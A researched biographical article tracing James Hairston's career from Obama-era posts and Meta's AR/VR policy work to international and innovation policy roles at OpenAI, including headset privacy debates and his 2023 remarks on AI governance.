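# James Hairston: career from Meta public policy to OpenAI

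## Education, government posts and policy work at Meta

James Hairston is an American policy executive with a law degree who works at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He joined in May 2023 and is now its Global Head of Innovation Policy. Earlier, he served in the Obama administration and then led policy on virtual and augmented reality at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

Corporate public policy staff represent a company to governments and civil society, and tell its product teams what law and public opinion will require. Inside the company, the job is closer to a legal adviser's than a lobbyist's, and much of it happens before a product exists. Natalie Chyi, a policy manager at Meta, counsels product teams on privacy, young users and openness, passes comments from outside experts and advocates to those teams, and briefs people abroad on new products, according to Metaverse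 Safety Week's *Natalie Chyi*. A director oversees such work worldwide. Dena Feldman, who later held Hairston's former title of Director of Policy for Reality Labs, covers Meta's Quest headsets and Ray-Ban camera glasses, according to AWE's *Dena Feldman*, a speaker page from an industry conference.

### Degrees and government posts

Hairston earned a BA in social studies from Harvard in 2007 and went straight to Stanford Law School, where he earned his law degree (JD) in 2010. The fullest list of his jobs is in The Org's *James Hairston*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts. It gives years for his degrees but not for his jobs, so most of the dates below are the earliest or latest possible, worked out from other events.

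| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2007 | BA in social studies, Harvard |
| 2010 | JD, Stanford Law School |
| Probably soon after 2010 | Research associate in economic policy, Center for American Progress |
| Between December 2012 and late 2013 | Program analyst, Hurricane Sandy Rebuilding Task Force |
| Obama administration, year unknown | Policy adviser to the head of the US Small Business Administration |
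| Year unknown | Manager of Global Policy Development, Facebook |
| Probably 2014 or later | Head of Public Policy, Oculus |
| Year unknown | Head of AI and AR/VR Policy, Facebook |
| By April 2021, and still after October 2021 | Director of Policy, Reality Labs |
| By spring 2023 | Senior Director of Policy, Reality Labs |

The Center for American Progress is a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party. Like many junior researchers, Hairston does not appear to have published anything there under his own name, so his economic views from those years are unknown.

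Hairston's next employer was the Hurricane Sandy Rebuilding Task Force. Sandy struck the East Coast on 29 October 2012, killed at least 159 people in the United States and damaged or destroyed more than 650,000 homes. President Obama created the task force on 7 December to plan the long-term rebuilding. Shaun Donovan, the housing secretary, chaired it, and its members were the heads of about two dozen departments and offices. The following month, Congress approved about $50 billion for the region. The task force had to set guidelines for spending that money and remove obstacles to rebuilding. It published its plan, *Hurricane Sandy Rebuilding Strategy* (2013), in August of that year and wound down soon afterwards.

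The plan contains 69 recommendations. Those with the greatest effect on federal spending included a process for ranking all large infrastructure projects together and mapping how they depend on one another, and guidelines for building them to withstand climate change, according to the housing department (HUD) in its announcement, *Hurricane Sandy Rebuilding Task Force Releases Rebuilding Strategy* (2013). Other chapters cover housing, insurance, small businesses and data sharing between federal, state and local officials. The staff spent much of their time on consultation. They approached nearly 450 people and organisations in the region and in Washington, tested proposals on them in workshops and roundtables, and briefed members of Congress and their aides.

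Hairston's name is on the staff list at the back of the plan, among more than sixty others and without a job title. The title "program analyst" comes from The Org. The list includes both the task force's own employees and officials on loan from other agencies, so he may have belonged to either group. He was living in New Jersey when the storm hit, and its damage drew him to the task force, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Bridging the Gap* (2026), an account of a talk he gave in April 2026. *Bridging the Gap* describes the task force as "focused on rebuilding public services through technology", which is much narrower than the plan itself. Parts of the plan involve technology, such as the chapters on data and on energy, but most of it concerns flood risk, buildings and money.

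The Small Business Administration (SBA), where Hairston advised the Administrator on policy, is the federal agency that supports small firms and lends to people and businesses after disasters. It had a large part in the Sandy recovery. By July 2013 the SBA and the federal emergency agency, FEMA, had together provided $3.8 billion in loans and assistance. Karen Mills, then the SBA's head, sat on the task force. It is uncertain whether Hairston worked for the SBA before or after his time on the task force. The Org's profile lists his Meta posts from latest to earliest, and if it keeps to that order throughout, the SBA came first. The Family Online Safety Institute's *James Hairston*, a shorter note from his Meta years, also seems to start with the latest post, but it lists these two the other way round, which would put the task force first. Neither source names the Administrator he advised.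 It was probably Mills if he had left by early 2014, since her successor, Maria Contreras-Sweet, took office on 7 April of that year, as Jackson Kelly's *Maria Contreras-Sweet Sworn-In as New SBA Head* (2014) records.

### Titles at Meta

Virtual reality (VR) replaces the wearer's view with a computer-made one, while augmented reality (AR) adds digital images to the real view. Facebook entered the field in 2014, when it paid $2 billion for Oculus, a young headset company with a prototype and an enthusiastic following among video game players. *Critical questions for Facebook's virtual reality* (Egliston and Carter, 2021) recounts that Oculus was at first a fairly independent subsidiary, which Facebook then steadily drew into its main business. Reality Labs, the division that makes the headsets, smart glasses and related software, grew out of Oculus. By 2021 the company was spending at least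 $10 billion a year on AR and VR.

Hairston began at Meta in a general post, Manager of Global Policy Development. He then became Head of Public Policy at Oculus, Head of AI and AR/VR Policy, Director of Policy for Reality Labs, and finally Senior Director. The Org lists the Oculus job apart from the Meta posts, so its place in this sequence is inferred. The post as Head of AI and AR/VR Policy is the earliest sign of AI work in his career.

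Only the directorship has firm dates. Hairston held the post by 21 April 2021, when he was on the speaker list of an event described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *AR + VR* (2021). He still held it after the company took the name Meta that October, since the note from the Family Online Safety Institute uses the new name. One Future of Privacy Forum page gives his title as both "Director of Policy, Facebook Reality Labs" and "Director of AR/VR Policy", evidently for the same job.

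In these years he also sat on the board of the International African American Museum in Charleston, South Carolina. He was still on it in 2023, after his move to OpenAI, according to *Jaimes [sic] Hairston*, his speaker page for the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy.

The same page says he spent "a decade" at Meta, where he led the virtual and augmented reality policy team. A full ten years before May 2023 would mean he started in May 2013, three months before the Sandy task force published its plan. That is possible only if he left the task force early and had already finished at the SBA. The University of Chicago account says he joined Facebook "several years" after the storm, which most readers would take to mean around 2015. The two accounts are fairly close if he arrived in late 2013 or 2014 and one writer rounded up while the other used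 "several" loosely. He was therefore probably at Meta for nearly a decade at most.

The notes are not independent of one another, so counting them does not settle the matter. The biography in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) matches The Org's text almost word for word, including the pronoun "they", which no other note uses for him, so the two count as one source. The Org's version also lists a 2020 LinkedIn certificate in managing time with Outlook. Hardly anyone but Hairston would have recorded that, so the text probably derives from his own LinkedIn page. The notes from the Family Online Safety Institute and the Future of Privacy Forum also share most of their phrasing, as such notes do when a speaker supplies them. Nearly everything about his early career therefore comes from Hairston himself. That is not suspicious, and the notes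 all agree on his degrees and employers, but the Sandy post is the only early job that a government document confirms.

### What a headset records, and who agrees to it

The policy problems of AR and VR start with the devices' need to track people. A Quest headset, for example, must continuously track the wearer's head and hands to keep the virtual scene steady as they move. Egliston and Carter cite figures from the Stanford researcher Jeremy Bailenson showing that commercial systems in 2018 typically tracked body movements 90 times a second, and that the best of them recorded 18 kinds of movement. Over twenty minutes, a system recording all 18 at that rate would take just under two million measurements of one person's body (90 × 18 × 1,200 seconds).

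The headset also has to track where the wearer is in the room. Software that Facebook calls Insight does this by using the headset's outward-facing cameras to map the surroundings. Facebook receives information about the safe play area when the wearer marks one out, and it collects an estimate of hand size and data on hand movements when the wearer turns on hand tracking.

Removing the wearer's name from such data does not make it anonymous. Egliston and Carter report a 2020 experiment by Miller and colleagues in which a machine learning program identified the right person 95.3% of the time from five minutes of VR data with all identifying details removed. The program was choosing among 511 people whose movements the researchers already had, which is far easier than finding a stranger among millions. But a company with an account for every headset is in a similar position to the researchers,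 because it already knows who its customers are.

The wearer consents by clicking through a licence during set-up. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a company may process even biometric data (bodily measurements that can identify a person) if the user explicitly agrees. Egliston and Carter object that the click is quick and the licence vague. They say Facebook was clear that it might collect hand size or room dimensions, but not about what it did with this data or might do with it later. Visitors who walk into the room have not agreed to anything, though the cameras that map the furniture can capture them too. Camera glasses raise the same problem in the street. Feldman's conference talk was about "bystander signaling", ways of letting people nearby know that a device is recording, which gives them notice but does not ask their permission.

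In shared virtual spaces, protecting users' privacy can conflict with keeping them safe. *Keeping People Safe in VR and Beyond*, a late 2021 company post by Andrew Bosworth, then head of Reality Labs, describes how Meta handles this in Horizon Worlds, its social VR application. The headset keeps a short recording of recent events and continually overwrites it. If a user reports someone for abuse, the recording goes to Meta as evidence, including whatever the other people present were doing. Meta may also send a safety specialist to watch a session remotely, and it tells the participants in a support message that they were observed and why. A company needs some record to check a complaint of harassment, but recording everything would put its users under surveillance. A Reality Labs policy team's job is to advise on choices such as how long the recording runs, where it is stored and who is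 told about it.

Egliston and Carter also argue that information about people's bodies and homes would be valuable to Facebook's advertising business, which earned most of the company's money, once combined with what the company already knew. They cite the terms of Facebook's licences and a patent it filed in 2017. They concede that the advertisements then running in some Oculus games used ordinary Facebook data, not headset data, so this part of their case is a prediction based on the company's incentives. Their evidence on anonymity is more concrete. Facebook promised in its licences that it removed identities from data on collection, but documents on its internal testing suggested that it could restore them.

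They extend the argument to work. Walmart used 17,000 Oculus headsets for training, with software from STRIVR that sorts learners into groups by their head, hand and eye movements. An employee whose promotion may depend on the session would find it hard to refuse. The sensors also don't work at all for some people. A wheelchair user may be unable to play a Quest game because the headset places the avatar at the wearer's real height, while the game puts its controls at a height meant for someone standing.

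Meta did not answer the article directly. Bosworth's post is mainly about harassment, but he also addressed data in it. He wrote that recording everything in VR indefinitely "would be a violation of people's privacy" and that the headset would run out of memory and power in any case. He also pointed to a two-year, $50 million fund for outside research and programmes, including work on safety and ethics at Seoul National University and the University of Hong Kong. Meta's *Building products with partnership and accountability* describes a council of academics, developers and civil society advocates that the company set up in the same year to advise Reality Labs while products and policies were still in development.

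These measures meet only part of the criticism. Keeping a short recording on the headset limits what Meta keeps of conversations, but it doesn't limit the hand and room measurements that Facebook's own terms allowed it to collect, or their use in advertising. Egliston and Carter had anticipated this kind of reply. They thought the company treated privacy as protecting individuals from rogue outsiders, and so avoided discussing what it gained from the data. A firm commitment never to use headset data for advertising would have answered them much better than a research fund. The advisory council is harder to judge, since outside advice matters only if a company is willing to change a product because of it.

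Nate Mitchell, an Oculus executive, acknowledged in an interview that VR "in the wrong hands" could track people more than they would expect. By then, Oculus had let Facebook write its privacy policy, according to Voices of VR's *Oculus VR Privacy Policy Serves the Needs of Facebook Not Users*. A head of public policy at Oculus would therefore have had to explain rules that Facebook wrote.

It is much less clear how Hairston himself argued these questions, because other people usually spoke for the company in public. Bosworth signed the post on safety. When Facebook published its principles for responsible innovation, its AR/VR privacy policy manager discussed them with a persistent critic of the company in Voices of VR's *A Candid Conversation with Facebook's AR/VR Privacy Policy Manager*. Hairston was not a listed speaker at either of two conferences on AR/VR policy organised by the Information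 Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. *The Augmented and Virtual Reality Policy Conference* (2021) listed no speaker from Facebook, and Christina Jackson, a public policy manager, appeared for the company at the *AR/VR Policy Conference 2022* (2022).

On 21 April 2021, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington group that works on data protection, held an online event ahead of a report on privacy and autonomy in AR and VR. It included a conversation recorded in virtual reality, followed by a live panel on uses, benefits and risks. The programme listed Hairston alongside the general counsel of Magic Leap, which makes AR headsets, a behavioural scientist who studies VR, one of the Forum's own lawyers, and Joseph Jerome of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The press does not seem to have quoted anything Hairston said there. Jerome had criticised the lack of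 basic parental controls on the Quest, and he later joined Facebook Reality Labs as a privacy policy manager, as The Information reported.

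## Roles at OpenAI since 2023

Hairston joined OpenAI in May 2023, before it grew from a few hundred employees to thousands around the world. His first task was to "stand up the policy team", with responsibility for AI governance, responsible deployment and relations with governments, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute, which hosted a talk by him in April 2026.

Taken literally, that is an exaggeration, because OpenAI had policy staff before Hairston arrived. OECD's *Irene Solaiman*, an undated profile, says Solaiman "leads Public Policy at OpenAI". The profile must predate Hairston's arrival, since Solaiman had moved to Hugging Face, another AI company, by 2022. In 2023, the Global Affairs department, which deals with governments, regulators and outside institutions, also had a Head of Strategic Partnerships, Lane Dilg. Dilg had spent more than 15 years in the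 public sector and run a city during the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to ViVE's *Lane Dilg*, a conference speaker page. Dilg may have started before or after Hairston.

OpenAI lacked policy staff in most of the world. It had no employees in India until April 2024, and its Africa lead started only in early 2025. The phrase therefore most likely means that Hairston had to build the international part of the team. The wording comes from the university's summary of a talk he gave to students nearly three years after the event, so it may compress what he said.

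### International Policy and Partnerships

Hairston's speaker page for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in October 2023 lists his title as "Head of International Policy". The Org lists it as "Head of International Policy and Partnerships", which the IGF page may have shortened. Policy staff talk to ministers and regulators about the rules for AI, while partnerships are joint projects with governments, universities or charities, which also build goodwill for a company in a country before it needs support there.

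The post covered only part of the world outside the United States. Hairston, by his own account, built teams across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Sandro Gianella led policy for Europe and the Middle East, and so dealt with the European Union, which was then writing the world's most ambitious AI law.

In April 2024 OpenAI hired its first employee in India, Pragya Misra, to lead public policy and partnerships there, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI makes first India hire* (Phartiyal, 2024). Misra had headed public affairs at Truecaller, a Swedish company that verifies phone contacts, and before that ran WhatsApp's campaign against misinformation at Meta. India was holding a general election, and the next government would decide how to regulate AI in a market of 1.4 billion people. Foreign technology companies had found India difficult because its lawmakers and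 regulators wanted to protect local firms.

The Africa post had a similar purpose but involved more partnership work. Emmanuel Lubanzadio, OpenAI's Africa lead, had run government relations in Africa for Twitter, where he arranged a meeting between its chief executive and Ghana's president before Twitter opened an office in Ghana. He then advised a UNICEF project on internet access. Four months into the OpenAI job, he had travelled from Kenya to Morocco and spoken to policymakers at an AI summit in Rwanda, according to TechCabal's *Emmanuel Lubanzadio, OpenAI’s Africa Lead, is running a marathon*. He described OpenAI as a "faraway company" whose value people might not grasp, so much of his work was explaining it. The partnerships included one with an accelerator that gives charities technical help and credits for OpenAI's models, and another with the telecoms company Orange to improve coverage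 of African languages.

Neither article mentions Hairston. The regions and dates match his account of the teams he built, so Misra and Lubanzadio probably worked in his part of the department. There is no public evidence that he chose either of them. Misra's years at Meta overlap with his, but this is weak evidence of a connection because Meta employed many policy staff.

### Changes above him

Hairston's published biographies do not name his manager, but the department's leadership changed during his second year. In August 2024 OpenAI made Chris Lehane its vice president of global policy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024). Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House and later run policy at Airbnb. By March 2025 he was chief global affairs officer, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new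 Trump era* (2025).

Axios also wrote in the same article that the leading AI companies had gone from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to arguing for policies that would help them grow and beat China. Hairston's original responsibilities, governance and responsible deployment, fit the earlier message better.

Infrastructure also became a larger part of OpenAI's dealings with governments. In May 2025, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon promoted OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments, on a panel in Malaysia. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "Infrastructure is destiny." The first pilot was in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI planned the first foreign deployment of Stargate, its project to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure. Hairston had built teams in the region that includes Malaysia, but these deals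 were large enough for a more senior executive to present. It is unclear how involved Hairston was in them.

### The move in 2025 and what became of his old job

Hairston changed jobs in 2025, apparently without a public announcement from OpenAI. By mid-November, his profile on The Org was headed "Global Head of Innovation Policy", but the biography below still listed him in the international post. This is common soon after a move, when someone has updated the title but not the biography.

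A second clue is a job advertisement, posted by 2 November, for someone to run OpenAI's Global Affairs work across Asia and the Pacific. *Head of Asia-Pacific, Global Affairs* is a later copy of the listing. According to the listing, the regional head would report to the vice president of Global Affairs, not to a head of international policy. That would make sense if Hairston had already left the international post, though OpenAI could have set up the reporting line while he was still in it. Autumn 2025 is a reasonable guess for the move, and mid-November is the latest possible date.

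The advertisement also shows how much OpenAI's international work had grown since its first hire in India. The Asia-Pacific head would lead policy staff in several countries, deal with heads of state and ministers, and run campaigns that combined product launches and commercial aims with policy. The job included advancing OpenAI for Countries and delivering computing projects with governments. Applicants needed at least 15 years' experience. The listing has since closed, so OpenAI has either filled or withdrawn the post.

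OpenAI does not appear to have named a direct successor to Hairston, but several people took charge of work that overlapped with his. In January 2026 Ann O'Leary became vice president of global policy, the title Lehane had held in 2024. She joined from the law firm Jenner & Block and had been chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and a policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). The same month, George Osborne, a former British finance minister based in London, took over OpenAI for Countries, as eWeek's *Ex-UK Chancellor Osborne Joins OpenAI* (2025) had reported in December that he would.

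Kwon oversees policy, legal, international and communications work, among other things, according to his speaker biography for GASA, an alliance against online scams. Hairston therefore probably reports up to him, but whether he does so through O'Leary, Lehane or someone else is not public.

The department's more recent growth has been in the United States. In September 2026 it added three people to work on state policy as state legislatures moved to regulate AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). One of them, Jessica Schumer, covers policy and partnerships in the Northeast, much as Misra was hired to do in India.

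### Innovation policy

Hairston's new job is organised by technology rather than by region, as his old one was. OpenAI uses the term "innovation policy" to cover frontier research (work on the most capable AI systems), devices and robotics. By April 2026 he was responsible for "health, devices, and robotics", according to *OpenAI Lunch & Learn* (2026), the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's notice for his talk.

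Frontier research may have been left out for brevity, but OpenAI soon gave part of that subject to someone else. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, announced in June that he would join on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he would report to Kwon and that his small new team would shape the company's policy on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI and the labour market. If Hairston's role once included those questions, it has probably narrowed.

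His subjects are also not central to OpenAI's main public arguments. The policy agenda it published in June has no heading for devices, robotics or health (OpenAI, 2026). That is less surprising if most of his work is internal. According to the university's account of his talk, he shapes plans for future technology and makes sure that the right teams take part throughout development. Advising colleagues on policy in this way was also much of his job at Reality Labs.

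### The speaker

OpenAI's first device came out of its purchase, in May 2025, of a hardware start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone. In January 2026 Lehane said that OpenAI was "on track" to unveil the device in the second half of the year, but he did not promise that it would go on sale by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). A month later, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) cited a report by The Information that it would be a smart speaker, due in early 2027. OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses.

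Most of what is known about OpenAI's speaker comes from Bloomberg, through other outlets. In July, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, reported that it has no screen, runs on a battery and has parts that move by themselves. In August, Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* described it as doughnut-shaped and costing more than $300. 鲍's fuller Chinese account of the same Bloomberg report, *OpenAI智能音箱定价逾300美元，iPhone设计之父操刀设计“甜甜圈”外形*, puts the price at $300 to $400 and the size at about that of an ice hockey puck. The speaker contains a camera, microphones and sensors for its surroundings, and it gradually learns about its owner to make conversations more personal. The moving parts show that it is responding, and a light shows when it is listening.

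Apple may delay the speaker. It has sued OpenAI over trade secrets and in August asked the court for an injunction. Apple alleges that OpenAI got one of Apple's long-standing suppliers to develop a similar metal finish by letting the supplier believe that Apple had approved. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to 鲍, it is unclear whether the complaint concerns the speaker, another product or a design that OpenAI has abandoned.

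The speaker's privacy problems would be familiar to someone who worked on headset policy. Its camera collects information about the household, and visitors have no more say in that than they do with a Quest headset. The listening light is a form of the "bystander signaling" that Feldman discussed. Unlike a headset, the speaker doesn't need to track its owner's head and hands. Glasses would be much closer to Hairston's old work. They also raise more privacy concerns, and 鲍 suggests that this makes a speaker easier to bring to market.

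This comparison is inferred from the products, and so is the idea that OpenAI gave Hairston the remit because of his years at Meta. No published account of the speaker mentions him. But OpenAI has recruited others from the same part of Meta for its hardware work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the Orion augmented reality glasses, joined in late 2024 to lead robotics and consumer hardware, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI hires Meta’s former Orion head to lead its robotics efforts*. Ha Thai, who had handled communications for Bosworth at Reality Labs, began leading device communications in June 2026, according to a summary of an Axios report.

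### Robotics without a robotics team

OpenAI's plans for robots have changed more often. It closed its first robotics team in 2020, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said this was because there was too little robot data and other methods offered a faster route to human-level AI. OpenAI resumed robotics work in 2024 and announced a partnership with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. Figure left the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI. OpenAI is now building its own humanoid, which chief executive Sam Altman wants to show publicly in 2027 (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

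In November 2026 OpenAI broke up the stand-alone team. The researchers joined the main research group, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined the part of the company that makes products. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week, and Shao found it empty.

The company says its researchers expected at the start of the year to build on Sora, its video generator, which needed some model of how physical objects behave. It says they then found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, could control robots directly, which weakened the case for a separate team. Money may also have played a part. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and Altman had already told staff to give up "side quests". A spokesperson said that the company remained committed to robots.

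The reorganisation could make Hairston's job harder to define. When one general model writes code, answers medical questions and moves a robot's arms, the robot's safety depends partly on decisions about the model, and Ball now handles policy on the most capable models. A robotics policy lead would still have plenty to do on the machine itself, such as what its cameras record in a home or who pays when it injures someone. The last dated source that gives Hairston's title is from April 2026, seven months before the team broke up, and there has been no public sign since then that he has left the post.

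## What he has said in public about governing AI

Hairston's fullest public statements on AI date from October 2023, five months after he joined OpenAI, when he spoke at two sessions of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto. He attended as the company's head of international policy and mostly said "we", so the transcripts record OpenAI's position as he presented it, which may differ from his own. The transcripts are live captions, which the IGF publishes with a warning about errors, and some of his sentences make little sense as printed. There seems to be no comparable record from 2024 or 2025. The next account of his views is a summary of the talk he gave in Chicago in April 2026.

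### Rules by sector, and common work on the strongest models

On 8 October, Hairston spoke on a panel to members of parliament from several continents (captions, IGF, *Facilitating trustworthy innovation*, 2023). The moderator, Prateek Sibal of UNESCO, asked how OpenAI wanted governments to regulate AI and how regulation related to innovation. Hairston began by describing a "listening tour" that OpenAI had just made around the world. He said concerns differed so much from place to place that no single regulatory solution would fit every country. Meanwhile, he said, companies should be open about what they were building and do more technical work on safety, without neglecting short-term harms. He also wanted every part of the world to share in the value that AI created.

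Sibal pressed him. Which harms did he mean, and which specific regulation was OpenAI calling for? He gave Hairston about a minute to answer.

Hairston referred the audience to OpenAI's system cards when discussing harms. A company publishes a system card with an AI model to report how it tested the model and which risks it found. The card for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, covers risks such as false statements, advice on weapons and leaks of personal information. Some of its findings came from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

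He said that countries might reach different conclusions about regulation sector by sector, for example in law, health and finance. OpenAI had put much of its effort into frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and he thought the world needed to agree on how to keep those safe. As an example of such work, he cited the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI had founded that July with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

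Hairston did not name a law, existing or proposed. A regulator can learn from a system card what a company found in its own tests, but the card doesn't oblige the company to fix anything. The Forum's founders were among the companies that any law on frontier models would bind. Hairston had only one minute, but OpenAI already had a more specific idea. In May, Altman had told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Hairston did not mention licensing in either Kyoto session.

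### A judge and a parliamentarian disagree

Eliamani Laltaika, a Tanzanian judge who had taught cybersecurity law for ten years, told the parliamentarians to legislate at once. He said they could pick a few problems that affected their people, pass a law and change it later, without first understanding all of AI. If they waited, cases would reach the courts anyway, and judges would have to work out their own answers from the common law. An MP from Cameroon had asked whether countries wanted to regulate AI only because they feared the unknown. Laltaika replied that laws can permit and assist as well as prohibit. A country could, for example, require anyone investing in AI there to train local engineers.

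He said parliaments could either add sections to their existing acts on education, data protection, intellectual property and cybercrime, or write a whole AI act. The first option is close to Hairston's sector-by-sector approach. Gambia had already tried something similar when its parliament widened the definition of computer systems in a 2009 communications act while its cybercrime law was still pending.

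Sarah Opendi, a Ugandan MP, wanted a dedicated AI law. She argued that AI affects health, education and agriculture, so amending one act after another would not work. Three quarters of Ugandans are under 35, and she worried about harm to children and about machines taking over human roles.

Her objection is harder for OpenAI to answer than for the maker of a single-purpose tool. The same model may draft contracts and explain diagnoses, so a flaw in it can turn up in every sector, and no health or finance regulator is responsible for the model as a whole. Hairston's plan allowed for common work on the most capable models, but through a forum of companies rather than the statute Opendi wanted. He did not respond to her directly. He had allies in the room, including the chair of a technology committee in Nigeria's parliament, who urged his colleagues not to "legislate to kill AI".

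### Languages outside the English-speaking web

Hairston was most frank about language. A Ghanaian MP asked how an AI farming tool could help a farmer in Ghana if the training data suited a farmer in Texas. Hairston agreed with the criticism. He said OpenAI had trained its models on a largely English part of the web, that their performance dropped outside the world's most spoken languages, and that this had to change, "full stop". An example came later at the same event, when Laltaika switched to what seems to have been Swahili and the live translation stopped working.

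Hairston cited a pilot with Iceland's government as evidence that OpenAI was working on the problem. The project predated his job at OpenAI. In May 2022, Iceland's president and culture minister took a delegation to American technology companies to show them the language data and software Iceland had developed, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. The visit led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company.

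OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers, who gave GPT-4 prompts, chose the best of its four answers to each, and edited that into an ideal answer. The edited answers were then used for further training. GPT-4 was already much better at Icelandic than its predecessors. It gave Donald Duck's correct Icelandic name, Andrés Önd, while GPT-3 had given a made-up name meaning "Donald the Fool". But GPT-4 still made grammatical errors after the first round of training.

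OpenAI says the method produced results with just 100 examples, whereas Miðeind had been disappointed after training GPT-3 on 300,000. The comparison makes the method look more effective than it was, because GPT-4 was already a far stronger model than GPT-3.

The 100 examples were also a small part of what Iceland contributed. According to the ministry, OpenAI had received more than four billion words of good Icelandic text by September 2024 and used it for GPT-4 Turbo and every later model. Iceland could supply this much text because it had run a national language technology programme from 2019 to 2023. The state paid the full cost of the core projects and released the results under licences that let anyone use them. The writers' union also agreed that authors could contribute manuscripts in shuffled fragments of about 500 words, normally without their names, to prevent a model from reproducing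 a book or imitating a particular writer.

All this supports Sibal's reply to Hairston in Kyoto. Sibal mentioned Masakhane, a community of researchers who build datasets in African languages, and said such communities need both resources and companies that listen to them. The Icelandic state paid for the data before OpenAI became involved. Many African languages have far more speakers than Icelandic but far less funding. Hairston had proposed partnerships to gather good language data, a role for international institutions, and government teams that would test the models and report their failures, but he did not say who would pay. The Icelandic ministry is also cautious, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether leading models can adequately support every language.

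The gap had not closed by late 2025. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) tested models on pairs of nearly identical Irish sentences, only one of which is grammatical. Three native speakers chose correctly 90.09% of the time on average, and the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse. The human sample was small, and newer models have since replaced those two. Still, GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4, and the task was easy for native speakers.

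Hairston asked governments for reports, but these are only useful if someone has built good tests. Icelandic is unusually well supplied with such tests. In late 2025 Miðeind's public leaderboard compared 59 models on six tests, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026). One test has the model inflect 300 adjective-noun pairs in all four cases, singular and plural, which knowledge of English won't help with. Another is a machine translation of an existing English test, so a bad translation could make a good model look wrong. The Icelandic ministry says OpenAI's developers used Miðeind's tests as a guide, and that results improved gradually with each new GPT model.

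### Three proposals to the parliamentarians

At the end of the session, Sibal asked each speaker for three ideas beyond legislation. Hairston's first was that countries should keep working together on the long-term safety of AI, even as their rules diverged by region and sector.

His second suggestion was that governments should teach their own staff to use the tools. He had said earlier that governments should start with low-risk internal tasks and keep the tools away from high-risk public services. Civil servants would learn where the models fail, for example in a local language, and could tell the developers. The advice is sensible, because officials regulate a technology badly if they have never used it, but following it would also bring OpenAI customers.

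The third was to set challenges in which people use AI to solve practical problems. He said local communities should design them so that outsiders did not decide what a country needed. This took up Laltaika's point that law can help people do things.

### The main session

Two days later, Hairston spoke in the Forum's main session on AI. His fellow panellists included Seth Center, a US State Department envoy, and Clara Neppel of IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards. According to the caption transcript, IGF's *AI that We Want* (2023), he repeated much of his case from the first session. He added that it was wrong to make governments choose between addressing present harms and the long-term dangers of more advanced AI, because companies and governments had to work on both. He also wanted international bodies such as the IGF to agree on benchmarks for judging progress,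 and to build on existing treaties and human rights law before inventing anything new.

An audience member who chaired Nepal's youth IGF said that 40% of people in her country were still offline, while those online faced disinformation made with generative AI. She asked how such a country could enter the digital economy and help to shape it. Hairston described two OpenAI projects. One was a grant programme called "democratic inputs to AI", which looked for ways communities could decide how AI systems should respond to local values. The other was a red teaming network, through which outside experts in security and other fields would test OpenAI's models. He invited people in Nepal to report language failures and other weaknesses. These projects could make OpenAI's models work better in Nepal, but they would not help people without an internet connection, and OpenAI would still decide what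 to do with the reports.

Someone from a Canadian university asked about the working conditions of people in poorer countries who help build AI. Hairston said that companies must pay them properly and that governments should act quickly if existing labour law left gaps. He spoke about the industry in general and gave no details about OpenAI's own contractors.

Another questioner asked for a yes or no on whether OpenAI had an emergency shutdown procedure. Hairston said that the company took reports of harm and could turn its tools off "by geography", and offered to discuss other kinds of shutdown afterwards. Cutting off a country's access would help if people there were misusing ChatGPT, but it would not deal with a dangerous model still running inside the company. Hairston did not say yes, though he may have known of other procedures that he could not discuss.

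When someone asked whether AI could help regulate AI, he moved further from the question and talked about synthetic data, which is machine-generated training data. He said it might fill gaps in languages or correct the under-representation of some regions, but humans would have to check it. Neppel agreed that it could be useful but pointed out that companies' efforts to make AI trustworthy were still voluntary and largely closed to outsiders. She wanted independent organisations to assess high-risk systems because a company that certifies itself has different incentives.

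Center's view was close to hers, although the US government was then relying on voluntary commitments from AI companies. He listed safeguards he thought nearly everyone would accept, including outside audits, because nobody could rely solely on developers to hold themselves to account. Hairston had welcomed outside testing in both sessions but did not call for a law requiring it.

### The Chicago talk

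Hairston had moved to innovation policy by the time he spoke at the University of Chicago on 16 April 2026, and his subject was broader. The only detailed account is an approving summary by his host, the university's Data Science Institute, which reports no questions from the students.

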